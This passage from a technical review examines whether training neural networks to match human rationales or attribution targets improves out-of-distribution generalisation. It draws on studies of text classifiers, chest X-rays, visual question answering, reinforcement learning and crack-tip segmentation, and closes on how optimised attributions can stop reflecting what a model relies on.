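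A shortcut is real evidence as long as it predicts the label. Removing it cannot raise the best achievable accuracy on data like the training data, because any rule that doesn't use the shortcut is also available when the shortcut is present. Removing it lowers that accuracy whenever the shortcut corrects mistakes that the other features alone would cause.

In the two-feature model used earlier, the effect of guidance on accuracy depends on the test set. The unguided model follows the shortcut, so its accuracy on new data is $q$, the share of new examples in which the shortcut agrees with the label. The guided model follows the true feature and is right 85% of the time, whatever $q$ is. Guidance therefore lowers accuracy by ten points when $q$ = 95%, as in training, and makes no difference when $q$ = 85%. It raises accuracy by 35 points if the shortcut becomes random ($q$ = 50%) and by 80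 points if the test data reverse the shortcut ($q$ = 5%).

In-distribution accuracy can also fall by less than ten points. If other features carry the same information as the shortcut, the model can ignore the shortcut without losing accuracy. A network trained on few examples is much less accurate than the best possible rule, so training it on rationales may narrow the gap. This is probably why Ross and colleagues reached 95% accuracy on their tiny images with fewer than 100 examples.

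### Text classifiers on unfamiliar text

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-Test*, designed a set of tests to measure how guided text classifiers cope with changed conditions. They trained a language model called BigBird to tell positive from negative snippets of film reviews in a dataset called SST, in which annotators had marked the telling words. They then tested it in three ways:

- **Unseen datasets** contain the same task in other material, here Amazon product reviews, Yelp reviews and long film reviews.
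- **Contrast sets** contain real examples that people have edited to change their meaning. A model passes an example only if it classifies the original and all its edited versions correctly.
- **Functional tests** contain artificial sentences, built from templates, that each check one ability, such as handling negation or typing errors.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers (for the contrast set, the percentage of examples passed), averaged over three training runs. Attention is the set of weights a language model uses to combine information from different words. Here, the weights in the last layer serve as the attribution. UNIREX trains an additional network to produce the attribution.

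| Attribution in the penalty | SST (in-distribution) | Amazon | Yelp | Long film reviews | Contrast set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 73.9 |
| Input gradient × input | 94.1 | 92.0 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 81.5 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 92.2 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 81.3 |
| UNIREX | 94.7 | 90.2 | 92.1 | 94.5 | 76.3 |

In-distribution accuracy hardly changed, so guidance did not noticeably remove a useful shortcut. The gains on unfamiliar text are larger, but the largest, on long film reviews, is also the least certain. The unguided model's accuracy on those reviews had a standard deviation of 6.8 points across three runs, so one unlucky run could account for much of the difference.

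All the guided models in the table use the penalty that worked best on reviews, the mean absolute difference between the attribution and the rationale. Other penalties could make predictions worse. With cross-entropy, UNIREX scored 74.7% on long film reviews, 15 points below the unguided model.

Joshi and colleagues also trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They measured macro F1, which is the F1 score averaged over the classes. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that a model finds with the share of its predictions of that class that are correct. On an unseen dataset, the unguided model scored 46.2 and the best guided one 55.3, but on the contrast set the unguided model passed only 17% of examples and the best guided one 19%. In the functional tests for both tasks, penalties on input gradients times inputs usually reduced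 the failure rate, while penalties on UNIREX's attributions increased it.

### How many rationales are enough?

For unseen datasets, a few well-chosen rationales may be enough. Joshi and colleagues supplied rationales for only 5% of the training texts, or roughly 350. They chose the texts in which the unguided model's highest attribution scores were lowest. Accuracy on long film reviews was 96.5%, compared with 95.5% when every text had a rationale and 92.4% when the 5% were chosen at random.

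Adding more randomly chosen rationales did not improve accuracy, which was 89.8% with no rationales, 86.2% with rationales for 15% of the texts, and 89.8% with rationales for 50%. Three runs per setting are too few to tell whether the dip at 15% is real. On the functional tests, failures fell only when all the texts had rationales.

Lists of sentiment words were a substitute that took even less work, because a program marked every listed word as relevant and nobody had to annotate individual texts. With these lists, the model guided by input gradients reached 95.8% on long film reviews and passed 83.5% of the contrast set, slightly more than with human rationales. But on the functional tests, most models guided by word lists failed more often than the unguided one. A list contains words like "good" and "bad" but doesn't show how "not" changes their meaning.

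Marking rationales takes time that annotators could spend labelling more texts. Crowd workers took an average of 110 seconds to mark a rationale in a text whose label they knew, and 141 seconds to label a new text. Starting from 1,000 labelled texts, Joshi and colleagues found that half an hour of marking rationales, enough for 16 texts, improved accuracy on unseen datasets about as much as 24 hours of labelling, enough for 615. Neither clearly helped on the contrast set, where the model passed 71.8% of examples before any extra work, 72.2% after the half-hour of rationales and 71.6% after the 24 hours of labelling. Only 48 hours of work made a clear difference there, and labels then helped more than rationales.

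### A repetition with more runs

In *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024) nearly repeated the film-review experiment, using the same family of language model and the same training data, but with 15 runs per setting instead of three. Guiding the model's attention raised macro F1 from 91.0 to 93.1 on long film reviews and from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp, while the score on SST stayed at about 94. Joshi and colleagues had reported accuracy gains of 6.3 and 2.7 points on the same two kinds of review. The measures differ slightly, but the larger experiment suggests that the true benefit is about a third of the original estimate.

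Part of the remaining gain came from guidance making bad runs rarer. Without it, a few of the 15 models did poorly on long film reviews and lowered the average. A developer could not solve this by training several unguided models and discarding the bad ones, because Ferreira and colleagues found that scores on SST did not predict which models would do well on other datasets.

Stronger guidance made predictions less accurate. Ferreira and colleagues required the explanation loss to fall almost as low as possible, using attributions that take the whole network into account. With input gradients times inputs, macro F1 fell to 91.6 on SST and 75.8 on long film reviews. With attention combined across all layers, it fell to 91.1 and 89.6. These were the only models whose attributions agreed better with the rationales under every attribution method tested. The milder guidance that improved accuracy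 had changed little except the attention weights it directly penalised, so it is unclear whether the marked words contributed to the gain.

### Shortcuts that nobody planted

Misleading cues that occur naturally in text are harder to isolate than cues planted deliberately. A model trained to recognise arguments about the minimum wage, for instance, may learn the vocabulary of wages instead of how people argue.

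In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) tested guidance on six existing text datasets without adding anything to them. The tasks included detecting arguments, hate speech and names. They trained four language models of 110 to 160 million parameters, three times each, with and without a penalty on attention outside the rationale. The penalty raised the average F1 in 6 to 8 of 14 versions of the tasks, depending on the model. Across all models, it did so in 27 of 56 comparisons, about as many as expected if guidance had no overall effect.

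The clearest success was on arguments. Guidance improved the F1 of BERT, an early language model that reads a sentence in both directions at once, by a relative 14% on new topics but only 1% on the training topics. This is what one would expect if the rationales had taught BERT to rely less on topic words. But the other three models, including ModernBERT, a newer model of the same type, gained nothing on new topics.

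Kamp and colleagues changed the models' default training settings only slightly, so more careful tuning might have produced more successes. They also note that guidance can lower a model's score by steering it away from a shortcut that had been helping it, which is the in-distribution drop described above.

### Chest X-rays from two hospitals

Medical images allow a more direct test, because researchers can collect X-rays from different sources and control how strongly the source predicts the disease. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) built two such tests in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. In one, a network had to detect an enlarged heart. 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from a Spanish collection and 10% from an American one, and the test set reversed these proportions. The rationale was a circle that excluded the edges of the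 image, where the two collections visibly differed.

The other test used chest X-rays of patients with and without pneumonia. The beam had passed through some patients from front to back and through others from back to front. Its direction was correlated with the disease in the training data, and the correlation was reversed in the test data. For this test, radiologists had drawn boxes around the signs of pneumonia. For comparison, Viviano and colleagues also trained and tested networks on versions of both datasets in which the source or direction did not predict the disease.

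One study compared an unguided network with five guided ones, each trained ten times. Only two of the guided networks used attributions, one through the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues and the other through GradMask, which penalises the input gradients of the difference between the two class scores. Feature matching penalises differences between the network's internal features for the original image and for a copy with the pixels outside the rationale shuffled. The adversarial method trains the network until a second network cannot tell the two sets of features apart. The last method trains on the shuffled copies.

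The results are in AUC, the probability that the network gives a random sick patient a higher score than a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and always scoring the healthy patient higher gives 0.

| Training | Heart, reversed | Heart, no shortcut | Pneumonia, reversed | Pneumonia, no shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
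| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Feature matching | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Shuffled copies | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |

Guidance often helped when the shortcut was reversed, though the original gradient penalty did not. GradMask's large improvement on pneumonia only brought a network that was usually wrong up to chance accuracy.

Viviano and colleagues conclude that guidance hurts performance when there is no shift. The table supports this for feature matching and for the methods that hide pixels, but the two attribution penalties left performance almost unchanged. The networks in the "no shortcut" columns were trained as well as tested without the shortcut, so the losses can't come from giving up a useful shortcut, which is the usual reason guidance lowers in-distribution performance. Some methods must have discouraged the networks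 from using legitimate evidence or made training harder.

### Better-placed attributions without better predictions

Viviano and colleagues expected networks with better-placed attributions to generalise better. They measured how much each network's highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the rationale, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. Overlap and AUC rose together on artificial images with a planted shortcut, but not on the X-rays.

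In the pneumonia test with the shortcut reversed, feature matching had the highest AUC (0.68) but slightly less overlap than the unguided network (0.08 versus 0.10). GradMask had the most overlap (0.17) but predicted no better than chance. In the heart test, the network trained on shuffled copies had the highest AUC but less overlap than the unguided network.

A likely reason is that a rationale marks a specific region, while the misleading cue may not be confined to one. The direction of the beam changes how the whole chest looks, including the lungs, so a network can detect it using only pixels inside the box. Viviano and colleagues add that a network may learn a pattern inside the marked region and then respond to the same pattern elsewhere. They tested only small datasets with strong shifts, and caution that attributions and generalisation might be more closely linked in other settings.

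Faruqui and Dubey (2026, *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*) found a similar separation on data without a deliberate shift. They trained networks to detect seven conditions in chest X-rays, with 1,000 to 3,000 positive images for each. The explanation loss penalised Grad-CAM maps whose strongest half fell outside boxes drawn by radiologists. They tested seven versions of this loss and an unguided version, each with four values of λ. This required 224 networks, with one run for each combination of condition, version and λ.

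Median accuracy stayed about the same as λ rose from 0.25 to 1, while the mean fell slightly because a few networks did much worse. For fluid around the lungs, the guided network's best validation accuracy was about one point below the unguided network's. Each setting was run only once, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

The attributions changed more than the accuracy, but not entirely as intended. As λ rose, a larger share of the whole map lay inside the boxes, but a smaller share of its strongest half did, although the loss was meant to increase that second share. The published formula may explain this. It counts each cell as either in the strongest half or not, and gradient descent cannot optimize such a count, so the training program presumably used a smoother quantity. All the tests used images from the same collection as the training data, so they could not detect the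 kind of benefit that Viviano and colleagues found under distribution shift.

### How tuning on shifted data inflates the gain

Viviano and colleagues chose λ, the learning rate and the stopping point using validation images with the same reversed shortcut as the test images. Their results show how well each method can work, but they are better than a developer should expect.

In the two-feature model, the whole gain of 35 points depends on tuning λ on shifted data. A developer who tuned it on data like the training data would keep the unguided model. In the X-ray experiments, the unguided network also benefited from the shifted validation images, through its learning rate and stopping point, but it had no λ to tune, so it could not take full advantage of them.

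Trying several values of λ can also make guidance look helpful by chance. Suppose that λ makes no difference and that accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points. If a researcher tries five values and reports the best score on the same shifted data, guidance will appear to add about 2.3 points on average. Viviano and colleagues used separate test data and fresh training runs, which largely prevent this second error but not the first.

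Joshi and colleagues avoided both by tuning on held-out SST texts. The penalty on input gradients times inputs scored best on those texts and was also among the best on unseen reviews, so a developer with no unfamiliar data could have chosen it. When some shifted data are available, a fair compromise is to tune on one kind of shift and test on another, for example by tuning on images from a second hospital and testing on images from a third.

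### Agents that learn from images

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns without labels, by trying actions and finding out which ones lead to more reward. Many agents do this with a Q-network, which takes an image $s$ and a possible action $a$ and predicts the total future reward, $Q(s, a)$. Such agents often fail when the background changes, even if the background has nothing to do with the task.

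Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, used the network's own attributions to make it less sensitive to such changes. Their method needs no human rationales. It computes an attribution map for the predicted reward and turns it into a mask $M$, which is 1 for the highest-scoring pixels and 0 for the rest. It then adds a consistency penalty to the usual loss $L_Q$:

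$$L = L_Q + \lambda\,\big(Q(s, a) - Q(s \odot M,\, a)\big)^2$$

The symbol $\odot$ stands for pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so the penalty is small if the network predicts the same reward when given only the pixels it rates as important. A separate step trains the network to predict the original image's mask from a blend of that image and a random photograph. This pushes its internal features to retain the locations of the important pixels and discard the photograph.

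Bertoin and colleagues trained agents on five simulated control tasks, such as making a figure walk or catching a ball in a cup, always with the same background. They tested the agents with videos as the background and, in a harder test, replaced the ground and shadows too. The table shows the total reward averaged over the tasks. The highest total reward on any one task was 985.

| Agent | Training conditions | New background | New background, ground and shadows |
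|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | 543 | 321 | 126 |
| Consistency penalty only | 781 | 647 | 362 |
| Mask prediction only | 940 | 789 | 375 |
| Both | 938 | 906 | 747 |

In the hardest test, either addition alone gained about 240 points, and the two together gained 621. The best competing method scored 468.

The comparison with the unguided agent overstates how much attributions help, because that agent never trained on blended images. SODA, an earlier method that uses blended images but no attributions, is a fairer baseline. It scored 430 in the hardest test, more than mask prediction alone. The main evidence that attributions help is therefore the result from combining mask prediction with the consistency penalty.

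Guidance also raised the reward under the training conditions. The background never changed during training, so it contained no information about what to do next, and the agent could ignore it without losing reward. A cue that did predict reward would be harder to handle, because the network would assign its pixels high importance and the consistency penalty would preserve their influence.

It is unclear why these maps would help, because Bertoin and colleagues computed them with guided backpropagation, whose pictures barely change when random numbers replace a classifier's weights. If the maps mostly outline visible objects, they could still help in these tasks, where the moving figure is what matters, but they might help less in a cluttered scene. *RL-ViGen* (2023) introduces a benchmark with a wider range of tasks and visual changes, and reports that no existing method could handle all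 of them.

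## Is it the content of the explanation that helps?

A guided model can outperform an unguided one for reasons unrelated to what the rationales mark. An explanation loss is an additional penalty, and almost any penalty restricts what a network can learn, which sometimes helps it generalise. The loss may also change the attributions without changing the evidence the model uses. Researchers check whether any penalty would work as well by replacing the human rationales with random or deliberately wrong ones. They check whether the model uses different evidence by testing it on inputs that contain only the intended evidence or only the shortcut.

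### Random cues in visual question answering

In visual question answering, a network answers a question about a photograph, such as "Is this food sweet?", by picking from a fixed list of answers. The network can use the wording of the question as a shortcut because some answers are much more common than others. The VQA-CPv2 dataset exposes this shortcut by distributing the answers differently in training and testing. Among its yes/no questions, "no" is more common in training and "yes" is more common in testing.

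Two methods from 2019, HINT by Selvaraju and colleagues and SCR by Wu and Mooney, used attributions to make networks rely more on the image. An object detector first divides the photograph into regions and describes each region $i$ by a list of features $v_{i1}, v_{i2}, \dots$ The attribution of a region is the sum of the input gradients of the answer's probability:

$$\phi_i = \sum_j \frac{\partial P(\text{answer})}{\partial v_{ij}}$$

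HINT penalises the network when these attributions rank the regions differently from human attention maps. SCR penalises it when an unimportant region has a higher attribution for the correct answer than an important one, or when the region with the highest attribution for the correct answer has an even higher attribution for a wrong answer. Both methods raised accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by eight to ten percentage points.

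Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated the training with wrong cues. One version inverted the human scores, so that the regions people had ignored counted as important. Two others gave every region a random score, which one kept fixed and the other redrew on each pass through the data. The table shows test accuracy averaged over five runs. The unguided network scored 40.1%.

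| Cues | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn in each pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The differences between the cues were not statistically significant. Networks with human cues and networks with wrong cues were either both right or both wrong on about 90% of questions. They matched the unguided network in this way on 81% to 86% of questions.

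According to Shrestha and colleagues, the penalties helped because they made the networks forget the answer frequencies of the training data. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. Nearly all the improvement in testing came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 41% to between 65% and 75%. Accuracy on number questions, which require the network to find and count objects, stayed between 11% and 14%.

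A network can gain a lot of accuracy on yes/no questions without using the image. Suppose "no" is correct for 70% of them in training and 30% in testing. A network that always answers "no" scores 30% in the test, while one that guesses at random scores 50%. Any penalty that stops the network from always answering "no" can therefore raise its accuracy by up to 20 points. On VQAv2, a related dataset whose answer frequencies are the same in training and testing, the same penalties lowered accuracy from 64% to between 59% and 62%.

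As a further check, Shrestha and colleagues dropped the cues and the attributions altogether. They trained the network to give every possible answer a score of zero, whether the answer was right or wrong:

$$L = \mathrm{BCE}(p, y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{BCE}(p, 0)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for scores between 0 and 1. With this penalty on only 1% of the training examples, accuracy reached 48.9%. The penalty contains no information about which answer is right. If an answer is correct in a share $q$ of comparable cases, and the penalty applies to all of them, the loss is smallest at a score of $p = q/(1+\lambda)$. With λ = 1, this halves every score and leaves the order of the answers unchanged. The benefit must therefore come from how the penalty disrupts training before the network reaches that minimum.

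Quintin guesses that random cues help by discouraging large input gradients, which makes the network's output change more smoothly. This may be true of HINT and SCR, but the zero-score penalty did as well without computing any input gradients.

Human cues look slightly better when the results are split by question type than they do in the totals. On questions whose answers were neither yes/no nor numbers, SCR scored 48.0% with human cues and 45.1% with random ones, compared with 47.2% for the unguided network. Random cues offset this with a larger gain on yes/no questions. Human cues also had an advantage with HINT, but it was less than one point. Even with human cues, only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's were properly grounded, meaning that the region with the highest attribution was among the three most relevant.

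*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) defends the human cues. It argues that object detectors often miss or misidentify the relevant objects, so many training and test questions contain nothing useful for the cues to point at. On the GQA dataset, it counts an average of 5.4 relevant objects per question if a detected region only has to be in the right place, but 2.6 if its content must also match. Such errors could hide a benefit of good cues, but they do not explain why random cues raised accuracy by eight points.

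### Four objectives and a control

Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022), in *VisFIS*, looked for a form of guidance whose benefit would disappear when the rationales were random. They also worked with image regions. A rationale $e$ marks each region as important or unimportant, and the program hides a region by replacing its features with −1. Let $x_e$ be the input with only the important regions visible and $x_u$ the input with only unimportant ones. Their method, VisFIS (visual feature importance supervision), adds four objectives to the usual loss:

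| Objective | What the model should do | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Answer correctly from the important regions alone | $\mathrm{CrossEntropy}(f(x_e), y)$ |
| Uncertainty | Favour no answer when it has only unimportant regions | $\mathrm{KL}(\text{uniform},\, f(x_u))$ |
| Invariance | Have zero attribution on unimportant regions | $\sum_{i \in u} \lvert\phi_i\rvert$ |
| Alignment | Have attributions that match the rationale | $1 - \cos(\phi, e)$ |

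The cosine is 1 when the attribution and the rationale are proportional. Only invariance and alignment involve attributions. Sufficiency and uncertainty use the rationale to create more training examples, much as annotators do when they supply counterexamples.

Ying and colleagues tested VisFIS on CLEVR-XAI, which contains computer-generated scenes of simple shapes with exact object masks, and on two datasets of photographs, GQA and VQA-HAT. They grouped the questions by their first few words and divided each group unevenly, so that question types common in training were rare in the out-of-distribution test, and vice versa. They chose their settings using in-distribution data. The table gives out-of-distribution accuracy.

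| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8% | 31.8% | 28.8% |
| Hiding random regions | 39.1% | 31.7% | 29.3% |
| HINT | 38.0% | 32.0% | 27.4% |
| SCR | 37.3% | 31.6% | 28.3% |
| VisFIS | 43.8% | 34.9% | 31.2% |
| VisFIS with random rationales | 33.3% | 29.9% | 27.5% |

VisFIS also improved in-distribution accuracy by one to three points. With random rationales, it did worse than the unguided model, so the content of the rationales clearly mattered here.

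The random version is an unfairly weak baseline, however. If a random rationale hides the relevant object throughout training, the sufficiency objective trains the model to give the right answer without seeing that object. The model can only do this by guessing from the question, which VisFIS is meant to prevent. Hiding different random regions each time is a fairer baseline, and VisFIS beat it by 4.7 points on CLEVR-XAI, 3.2 on GQA and 1.9 on VQA-HAT. The benefit also depends on how the questions are divided. In the main experiment on CLEVR-XAI, VisFIS beat the unguided model by 7.0 points, but on three new random divisions it led by only 2.4 to 3.4 points.

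Ying and colleagues then randomised the rationale for one objective at a time and kept the human rationales for the other three. On CLEVR-XAI, random sufficiency targets reduced out-of-distribution accuracy from 43.8% to 36.7%, which erased the whole gain. Random alignment targets reduced it to 39.6% and random uncertainty targets to 41.9%. With random invariance targets, accuracy was 44.2%, slightly higher than with human ones.

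The invariance objective most resembles the original gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues. In this experiment its benefit, if it had any, didn't depend on which regions it penalised, which agrees with what Shrestha and colleagues found for HINT and SCR. The alignment objective also works through attributions, but it lost about four points when its targets were random. On its own, with human targets, it raised accuracy from 36.8% to 41.6%, more than any other single objective. Guidance through attributions can therefore give a model real information, though not every form does.

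### When plausible attributions accompany correct answers

VisFIS does not seem to work by making attributions more plausible. Across the models that Ying and colleagues trained on CLEVR-XAI, average plausibility hardly predicted accuracy (a correlation of 0.14). The full VisFIS model's attributions were also less plausible than the unguided model's, with a rank correlation with the human rationales of 0.23, compared with 0.29.

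Ying and colleagues found a clearer relationship between plausibility and accuracy when they sorted four million individual predictions by the fidelity of their attributions. They measured fidelity by checking whether the model stayed confident in its answer when given only the highest-scoring regions, and became less confident when those regions were removed. When fidelity was high, predictions with the most plausible attributions were correct about 90% of the time, compared with about 12.5% for those with the least plausible. When fidelity was low, plausibility had essentially no relationship with accuracy.

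This is what one would expect if fidelity measures how well an attribution reflects what the model used. If a faithful attribution misses the relevant object, the model used something else, so its answer is probably wrong. An unfaithful attribution provides no information about what the model used, wherever its high scores are.

Ying and colleagues caution that the relationship may not be causal. An easy question may lead to both a correct answer and a well-placed attribution. In that case, moving the attribution would not improve answers to difficult questions. The finding is more useful for interpreting attributions than as evidence of how training on them works.

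Ying and colleagues found that such measures did not improve predictions of out-of-distribution accuracy, which developers often lack the data to measure directly. The team scored about a hundred models on how well they met the sufficiency, uncertainty and invariance requirements on in-distribution data. In-distribution accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.86 with out-of-distribution accuracy, and adding the three scores gave 0.85.

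### Stress fields and misleading corners

Rationales can also come from physics. In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2026) trained networks to find the tip of a fatigue crack in an aluminium sheet. Given a map of how far each point on the surface moves under load, the network marks the pixels where it locates the tip. An unguided network tends to rely on the path of the crack, where the measurements contain artefacts. The stress field around the tip should be better evidence, and a standard formula, the Williams series, describes its shape.

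Talies and colleagues made two targets from this field. The binary target is 1 where the stress exceeds a threshold and 0 elsewhere, and the graded one fades gradually. They also made two deliberately misleading targets: a square in the bottom right corner of the map, and a pair of fading spots in the two right-hand corners. They trained ten networks with each target and ten without guidance. The guided networks learned from labels alone for 30 passes through the data, then from the joint objective with λ = 2. The attribution method was Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM.

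| Target | Validation loss | Reliability on the most distant data |
|---|---|---|
| Stress field, binary | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Stress field, graded | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| One corner | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Two corners | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 |

The validation loss is 0 when the predicted and labelled pixels match perfectly and 1 when they don't overlap at all. The stress-field targets gave a significantly lower loss than the misleading targets or no guidance, which did not differ significantly from each other. A penalty that drew the network's attributions towards an arbitrary place was therefore not enough to give the full benefit.

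The second column is harder to interpret. The most distant data come from a specimen of a different size under different loads. Nobody has labelled the crack tips in these images, so Talies and colleagues define reliability as the share of images in which the network marks exactly one connected region. This measure does not check whether the region is in the right place, so a network that marked the same wrong spot in every image would have a reliability of 1.

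Physical knowledge also did not consistently raise reliability. The binary target had the highest score, but the graded one had the lowest, and its ten networks differed widely (standard deviation 0.28). Together, the two stress-field targets were not significantly more reliable than no guidance. The binary target alone was (p = 0.015), but Talies and colleagues singled it out because it had performed best, and they compared it with four alternatives. A standard correction for four comparisons would raise the p-value to about 0.06.

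Because the loss fluctuated during training, Talies and colleagues also took each network from the pass with the lowest validation loss and reported that loss. They acknowledge that this makes the figures too favourable, but argue that the comparison is fair because they applied the same rule to all conditions. That is true if the loss fluctuates equally in each condition, but if guidance makes it fluctuate more, guided networks will reach lower minima by chance.

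The physical and misleading targets differ in more than physical meaning. Talies and colleagues used one fixed stress field for all the images and positioned it using the hand-labelled crack tips. Each stress-field target therefore shows where the crack tip is, while the corner targets are the same for every image. The stress field may have helped simply by acting as a second, larger label. A plain disc centred on the labelled tip would test this, but Talies and colleagues did not include one among their four targets.

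### Planted shortcuts and four measures

None of these experiments measures how a known shortcut affects both the model's behaviour and its attributions. Dembinsky and colleagues built a dataset for this purpose. Each image shows a piece of clothing from Fashion-MNIST on a photographic background from CIFAR-10, and the network must recognise the clothing. The shortcut is a coloured square in the top left corner, the type of background, or a tint over the whole image. It matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. In one test set the shortcut is as predictive as in training, and in another it is random. The outline of the clothing serves as the rationale.

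Dembinsky and colleagues trained two architectures, a convolutional network (ResNet18) and a vision transformer pretrained on a large collection of photographs. They trained each with the four VisFIS objectives separately and with all four together. They tried five values of λ with five runs each, and trained the unguided models ten times. They compared the models on accuracy with a random shortcut, reliance on the clothing, plausibility and fidelity.

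The most successful objective was sufficiency, which here means training on images with everything except the clothing removed. It raised accuracy with a random shortcut by up to 4.8 points on average. Invariance and alignment, which constrain the attributions, raised it by at most 1.6 points, although they increased the share of the attribution on the clothing by up to 14 points on average. The uncertainty objective rarely improved accuracy.

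Sufficiency helped most with the coloured squares and with backgrounds that strongly predicted the class, where keeping only the clothing removes the shortcut. A tint also covers the clothing, so it remains in the cut-out, and the gains there were smaller and less regular. When the training images contained no shortcut, none of the objectives helped noticeably. This counts against the idea that training on cut-out objects is just a general form of regularisation, because that should help even without a shortcut. A control with randomly placed cut-outs would have settled the question more directly, but the study did not include one.

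To measure reliance, Dembinsky and colleagues tested each model on images that contained only the clothing and on images that contained only the shortcut, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first:

$$\Phi = A_{\text{clothing}} - A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

A positive value means the model does better with the clothing alone. A model that scores 40% on clothing and 90% on coloured squares has a value of −50 points. Sufficiency moved the models towards the clothing most consistently, mainly with squares and highly predictive backgrounds. Invariance and alignment had smaller and less consistent effects.

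The plausibility results suggest why. The explanation loss used input gradients as its attributions, and the researchers evaluated the trained models with six attribution methods. Plausibility improved most clearly for the three methods based on gradients, including Integrated Gradients, and less clearly and consistently for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which change the input and observe the output. If the networks had come to rely on the clothing, these three methods should have detected it too. Training seems to have changed the networks' gradients more than their reliance on the clothing. Viviano and colleagues had found a similar gap in chest X-rays, where better-placed attributions did not come with better predictions.

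For fidelity, Dembinsky and colleagues removed the pixels of each image in two orders, once starting with the highest attributions and once with the lowest. Let $M_i$ be the share of predictions that remain the same after $i$ steps of the first kind, and $L_i$ the share after $i$ steps of the second. The score is a weighted sum of the differences between them,

$$\sum_i w_i\,(L_i - M_i), \qquad w_i = \Big(1 - \frac{i-1}{n}\Big)^3,$$

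where $n$ is the number of steps. It is high if removing supposedly important pixels changes predictions quickly while removing unimportant ones does not. The weight $w_i$ is 1 at the first step and shrinks quickly, so the early steps count most.

Fidelity did not rise with the other measures. When the background matched the class in 95% of training images, sufficiency made the convolutional network more accurate and more reliant on the clothing, but fidelity fell for all six attribution methods. When coloured squares were the equally predictive cue, the four objectives together improved accuracy, reliance on the clothing and plausibility, but fidelity fell again. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the attributions had shifted towards the clothing more than the model's behaviour had. The unguided network's attributions could score well on fidelity because they pointed to the square, which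 the network did rely on.

Combining the four objectives was not consistently better than using the best one alone, although it had been for Ying and colleagues. This may be partly because Dembinsky and colleagues tuned λ separately for each objective and did not tune the weights for the combination.

It is unclear how they chose λ. According to the main text and figure captions, they chose it by test accuracy, but according to an appendix, they tuned it on validation data. If the main text is right, picking the best of several values inflates the gains. With a standard deviation of two points between runs, the best of five medians, each from five runs, would be about 1.2 points too high on average even if λ had no effect. That would account for most of the 1.6-point gain from constraining attributions, but only a quarter of the 4.8-point gain from sufficiency. They tried five values of λ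 for every objective, so the ranking of the objectives is more trustworthy than the sizes of their gains.

### Why an optimised attribution can stop being evidence

Dembinsky and colleagues relate their findings to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target. An attribution is an indirect measure of what the model relies on. Before training on attributions, a low score for the shortcut is some evidence that the model ignores it. Afterwards, the score may be low because training reduced it without stopping the model from using the shortcut.

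A single unit is enough to show how this can happen. Let the shortcut $x_2$ be −1 or +1, and let the network use it through the term $w\tanh(kx_2)$, where tanh is a smooth curve that levels off at −1 and +1. At either value of $x_2$, the input gradient of this term is

$$wk\,\big(1 - \tanh^2 k\big).$$

With $k = 1$, the gradient is $0.42w$, and switching the shortcut from −1 to +1 changes the output by $1.52w$. With $k = 5$, the gradient is less than $0.001w$, but the switch changes the output by $2w$. Raising $k$ from 1 to 5 therefore shrinks the attribution almost to zero, even though the network relies more on the shortcut.

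Starting from $k = 1$, training can lower a gradient penalty by reducing $w$ or by increasing $k$. Reducing $w$ removes the shortcut, but it also makes the prediction loss worse because the shortcut predicts the labels. Increasing $k$ hides the shortcut without making the prediction loss worse, so fitting the labels pushes training towards increasing $k$.

Integrated Gradients would detect this evasion. With a reference of 0, the attribution at $x_2 = 1$ is $w\tanh k$, which rises from $0.76w$ to almost $w$ as $k$ goes from 1 to 5. But it can also miss inputs that matter, such as pixels that equal the reference input, and training with the explanation loss could make a network depend on those.

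The misleading targets in the crack experiment are a practical example. The attribution maps moved towards the corners, although they matched these targets less closely than other networks' maps matched the stress fields. The networks still found the crack tips about as well as the unguided ones. Talies and colleagues also measured fidelity by adding noise to the highest-scoring pixels first, where a smaller area under the resulting curve means higher fidelity. Optimising an attribution reduced its fidelity when the target conflicted with the task and increased it when the target fitted the task. During guided training, the area grew from 0.47 to 0.59 with the single corner as the target, but shrank from 0.51 to 0.36 with the binary stress field and from 0.47 to 0.31 with the graded one.

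Dembinsky and colleagues cite work in which other researchers deliberately produced misleading attributions, by altering inputs or specially training models, while hardly changing the predictions. An explanation loss rewards the same outcome even when the developer doesn't intend to mislead, because it measures only the attribution, so any change to the model that improves the attribution lowers the loss.

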